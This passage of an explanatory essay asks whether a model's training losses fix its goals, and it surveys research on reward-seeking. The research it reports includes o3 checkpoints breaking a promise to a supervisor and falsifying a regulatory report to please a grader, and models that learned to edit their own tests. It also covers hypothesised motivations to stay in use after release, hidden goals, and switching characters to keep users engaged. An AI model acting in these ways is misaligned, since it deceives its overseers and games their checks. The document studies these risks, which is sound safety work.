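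Inferring a model's goal from its training loss first requires choosing a loss, and a finished model has been trained on several. Suppose a user asks a factual question, and the model's best guess has a 0.3 probability of being right.

| Supposed goal | Predicted reply |
|---|---|
| Low next-token loss | The best guess in about three of ten samples, and other answers in the rest |
| Passing a right-or-wrong check | The best guess every time |
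| A high score from a reward model | Whatever raters tended to prefer, such as a confident tone or an admission of doubt |
| Matching a teacher model | Whatever the teacher would write |

The order of the stages does not determine which loss to treat as the model's objective. The last loss was applied most recently, but in a distillation stage it may measure only how closely the model matches a teacher. The next-token loss was applied to by far the most text, but later stages change many of the habits it produced. A weighted sum of the losses would be a principled choice if developers had trained on that sum with constant weights, but staged pipelines apply the losses at different times.

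Even if a model were trained on a single known loss, that loss would not determine the model's goal. With 0/1 rewards, a network whose goal is to fulfill the user's request and one whose goal is to pass the tests can earn the same score. Pretraining has the same problem. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists several things a pretrained model might be, including a loose collection of heuristics, an agent that minimizes its loss, an agent that maximizes its long-run accuracy and a predictive model of the world. The last two could make identical predictions on a fixed set of training text, even though the agent might try to acquire more computing power and a pure predictor would not.

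### Reward as a target and reward as an update

The case for the shortcut is strongest in reinforcement learning, because working out what earns reward is useful on almost any task. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made this argument in a reply to *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022). He expects a policy that chooses actions that lead to reward to outperform one that tries to complete the task, so gradient descent should select it over time. If one coding problem in 20 has a faulty test that rejects every correct program, a model that always writes correct programs earns an average reward of 0.95, while a model that writes whatever the tests accept earns 1.

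Turner argues that "the model pursues reward" does not follow from "training selects for reward". In the update rules described earlier, the reward is only a coefficient that scales a change in the weights. That change strengthens whatever computation led to the action, which may have nothing to do with reward. Turner imagines a person who presses a button to reward an AI for putting trash in a can. The training strengthens routines for recognizing and picking up trash. If the AI later learns how the button works, training will not have reinforced pressing it.

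Turner also argues that the selection argument proves too much. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but few people make that their aim. Training that selects for reward also selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded goal is the only red object in every training environment, training selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as it selects for getting reward.

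One of Turner's arguments from 2022 does not apply to language models. He argued that a system would form other values before it knew what reward was, and so would learn about reward too late for it to become the system's main goal. But a language model has read about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen any reasoning about reward that the model already does, just as it can strengthen other reasoning. Turner has since conceded this point and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that standard reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a system that mainly pursues its reward signal. He also distinguishes such a system from one that finds unintended solutions, for example by writing the expected test answers into a program.

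Another objection is that the learned process may itself optimize reward, even if the training algorithm only adjusts weights. Suppose a network repeatedly chooses between two levers. One gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and occasionally these probabilities swap. A network with no memory that has learned to pull the left lever will keep pulling it after a swap, until further training changes its weights.

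A network that receives its past choices and rewards as input can learn a better rule from the same training algorithm. Each miss multiplies the odds that the levers have swapped by nine. If the probability of a swap starts at 0.01, three misses in a row bring the odds to about 7 to 1 in favour, and the network should change levers. It can do so with frozen weights, because the learned procedure responds to reward. Language-model agents often get similar information from test results and error messages as they work.

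This example shows that a reward-optimizing process can arise, but not that it usually will. The disagreement in the discussion of Turner's essay depended largely on how closely reward and the intended outcome match during training. Christiano doubted that limited exploration in training would lead a model to value task completion instead of reward, unless the two matched perfectly in practice. Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, answered that if they match in the first few examples, a model could come to value task completion and later avoid situations that would change what it values. Faulty tests and graders with exploitable preferences make a perfect match unlikely, but a model may rarely encounter those flaws before other habits are well established.

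### Measuring reward-seeking

When reward and the intended outcome agree, behaviour alone cannot show which one a model follows. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed about the grader, the automated process that scores their output. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. They fine-tuned another copy on documents that reversed these preferences. None of the documents showed a model acting on the preferences, so the models had no example to imitate.

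In the test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by using that tool. The models were checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
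| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that only tried to finish its tasks would have broken the promise in both conditions. When the documents favoured honesty, the late checkpoint usually gave up the task, although in those documents OpenAI's leadership wanted it done. This resembles the behaviour of a reward optimizer, which Turner defines as a model that reliably prefers reward without a finished task to a finished task without reward. But Turner's current prediction also requires the model to try to tamper with the reward signal, and it did not.

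The difference between conditions is more informative than either rate alone. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break promises much less often than it originally did, probably because they drew attention to honesty. In a second test, where the model could falsify a report to regulators, the late checkpoint was also much more sensitive to the grader's preferences.

Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with harmless features of code, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. Over 14 coding evaluations, the late checkpoint followed the grader's preference more strongly than the early one did, whether that preference conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the conflict was between two of those other authorities, the results changed much less during the run. This pattern is hard to explain as a general improvement in learning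 from the documents, although the shift toward the grader was weak or uncertain on some evaluations.

Training that rewarded cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained versions of two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that learned to edit their own tests. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for its cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

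Højmark and colleagues validated the method on three models they had trained to please a known authority. It usually identified the right authority, but the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly on three of four evaluations. The o3 results come from a single run and mostly short tasks, and they do not describe the deployed model. The method also does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid modification.

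A real incident also suggests this. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that a group of misbehaving OpenAI agents seemed motivated mainly by learning how an evaluation scored them.

### What the reward conditions on

A model might also earn high reward without pursuing it, by predicting text that fits a condition. Hubinger and colleagues call this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, after reinforcement learning from human feedback. On this hypothesis, the finished model is still a predictor, and training has changed the condition its predictions are based on. The derivation of reward training as Bayesian conditioning supports the hypothesis in an ideal case, but several conditions may fit the reward equally well.

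In *Interactions with other approaches*, part of the same work, Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a reward for helpfulness. Training might lead the model to predict what a very helpful AI would write, or what an AI pretending to be helpful would write. If both AIs would write the same replies during training, either prediction earns the same reward.

Suppose the base model assigns the sincere AI a probability of 0.10, the pretending AI 0.02 and all other authors 0.88. If only the two AIs write acceptable replies, conditioning on acceptance raises their probabilities to 0.83 and 0.17, but the ratio stays at 5 to 1. Lowering β or collecting more replies to the same prompts would not change the ratio, because neither provides evidence that distinguishes the two AIs. To change it, developers would need different pretraining data, or prompts on which the pretending AI behaves differently.

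Some rewards do identify a condition. A reward of 1 when a camera image contains a cat, and 0 otherwise, corresponds to conditioning on a cat in the image. A reward for beautiful images is less clear, because the model might predict a more beautiful world or pictures that appeal to the particular people who rate them. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking people for the probability that an output has some property, and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. With β = 1, the tilted distribution then conditions on a definite event, at least according to the people's estimates, but a pretending AI could still satisfy that condition.

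The hypothesis may also be wrong. Hubinger and colleagues are uncertain whether a model is still a predictor after reinforcement learning or has become some kind of agent. They mention the loss of variety after training as one sign that real models depart from the ideal, possibly in more serious ways too.

### Selected characters and selected motivations

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops the conditioning view into an account of AI assistants. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is then evidence about the Assistant's character. If the Assistant inserts security flaws into code without being asked, that is evidence that it is malicious or careless. This would explain why training on such code can make a model say, in unrelated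 conversations, that it wants to harm people. When the user requests the flawed code, the same reply is evidence only of obedience, which fits the results of inoculation prompting.

On this account, goals belong to the character, which may have acquired them from text that was never rewarded. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about concealing a secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that Claude's later training encouraged that goal. More likely, the model supplied a goal that such a character would have in the text it was trained on.

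Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant explains everything, and they think the view that fine-tuning is simply conditioning goes somewhat beyond the evidence. They also say a system could acquire a goal that none of its characters has. For example, if training rewards long conversations, the model might learn to switch characters whenever a user seems bored. Each character could be sincere even though the switching served to keep the user talking. They expect that much more reinforcement learning could create more opportunities for such goals, but they did not find their account less useful as reinforcement learning increased during 2025.

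In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) argue that a pattern of computation gains influence if the actions it causes lead training to reinforce it. Several motivations can do this equally well, because each leads to high reward in training. They lead to different behavior when the incentives change, for example if developers credibly offer a high reward for a harmful act.

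| Motivation | Why it leads to high reward in training | Likely response to the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | It aims at reward directly | Accept, even if developers then withdraw the model |
| Influence after release | High reward helps the motivation to survive training | Refuse, to remain in use |
| A long-term goal in the world | Release gives the model a chance to pursue the goal | Probably refuse, for the same reason |
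| A collection of habits | Each habit suits some of the training tasks | Depends on the habits |

The motivation developers intend, such as following instructions, is at a disadvantage whenever disobeying instructions would earn more reward. It may still prevail, because training stops before behaviour is optimal and because a model may acquire some motivations more easily than others. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the result to a Bayesian posterior, in which a higher prior can outweigh a somewhat better fit to the data. Motivations can also depend on context. Mallen and Shlegeris cite an Anthropic experiment in which a model pursued reward hacks in coding but behaved well in chat.

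Even the claim that a model seeks reward can refer to several goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes a model that seeks reward for a whole task from one that seeks the later rewards credited to its current action. If a single reward arrives at the end and later rewards are not discounted, the two quantities are equal at every step, so training cannot distinguish the two goals. The quantities differ when different actions receive different rewards, and a model that cares only about the reward credited to one action would have less reason to cooperate with its own later actions.

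The two accounts are compatible in a pipeline with several stages. Imitation makes some characters and motivations likely at the start of reinforcement learning, which then strengthens those that score well. Neither account yet predicts which will dominate. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges an important omission, which is how a model's own reflection affects what it values.

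### Published specifications

Developers also publish descriptions of the behaviour they want. OpenAI has the Model Spec, which it reorganized in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Anthropic has written a constitution for its Claude models. Training cannot directly minimize a written statement of intentions, so these documents affect the weights only if developers turn them into demonstrations, criteria for a judge or some other training signal.

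Converting a specification into training signals can change what training favours. For example, developers may specify that a model should admit uncertainty, while right-or-wrong grading in the same pipeline encourages it to guess. The specification still accurately describes the intended model, but not the behaviour this grading rewards.

A specification can also enter training as ordinary text. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment that trained a model on statements that an assistant named Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no demonstrations. They think Claude's constitution helps create the character it describes. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that a specification could make it easier for a model to acquire the intended motivations.

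Whether the finished model follows its specification is a separate question that can be answered only by observing its behaviour. The most useful situations to observe are those where following the specification and satisfying the likely grader require different behaviour. The experiments on o3 provide some evidence by putting the grader in conflict with OpenAI's leadership, but they did not test the Model Spec itself, which Højmark and colleagues acknowledge might influence the model more than the grader does.

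### Coherent goals without a single loss

Training a model with many losses doesn't rule out a coherent goal either. People learn from parents, schools and employers who reward different things, and many still pursue stable aims. In the earlier example of the two greetings, no function improved at every stage, yet "it greets people in English" described the final model well.

Researchers can directly test whether a model's preferences are coherent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. They found that the larger the model, the better its choices fitted a single utility function, which assigns each outcome a numerical value.

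Finding that a model's choices fit a single ranking of outcomes is informative, whereas a reward constructed afterwards can be made to fit any model. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, and there are about 35 trillion ways to choose one outcome from each pair. Only 3.6 million of these agree with a strict ranking of all ten, so random choices would fit a ranking about once in ten million attempts.

Coherent survey answers can still mislead about a model's goals. A forced-choice question makes a model pick an option even when it has no preference, and the wording or order of the options may affect which one it picks. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the values models express in surveys can change considerably with the format of the question. Consistent answers may also describe how a model talks about outcomes without predicting what it does when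 it has tools and a task.

In a less direct test, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which the model tends to prefer, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water, which it strongly disfavors. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The preference appeared across 50 versions of the prompt, while the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

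The next-token loss favours equal probabilities for a fair coin, and later training mostly concerns the Assistant's replies rather than the user's messages. The bias therefore suggests a preference that extends beyond the text developers trained it on. But the test used only five favoured and five disfavoured tasks, so it shows that the model distinguishes extremes and gives little evidence of how it would rank ordinary tasks.

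Training on several losses could favour one general goal. Every kind of graded task can reinforce a disposition to work out what the current grader rewards, whereas a habit that suits only one kind of task is reinforced only on that kind. *Physics of RL* formalizes this idea for reinforcement learning in diverse environments, assuming that what a model learns in one environment transfers to the others. The argument applies mainly to the reward stages, because pretraining and SFT have no grader whose judgment the model could anticipate. Within the reward stages, adding more kinds of reward might make a model's behaviour harder to describe with any one reward function and easier to describe as seeking whatever is rewarded.
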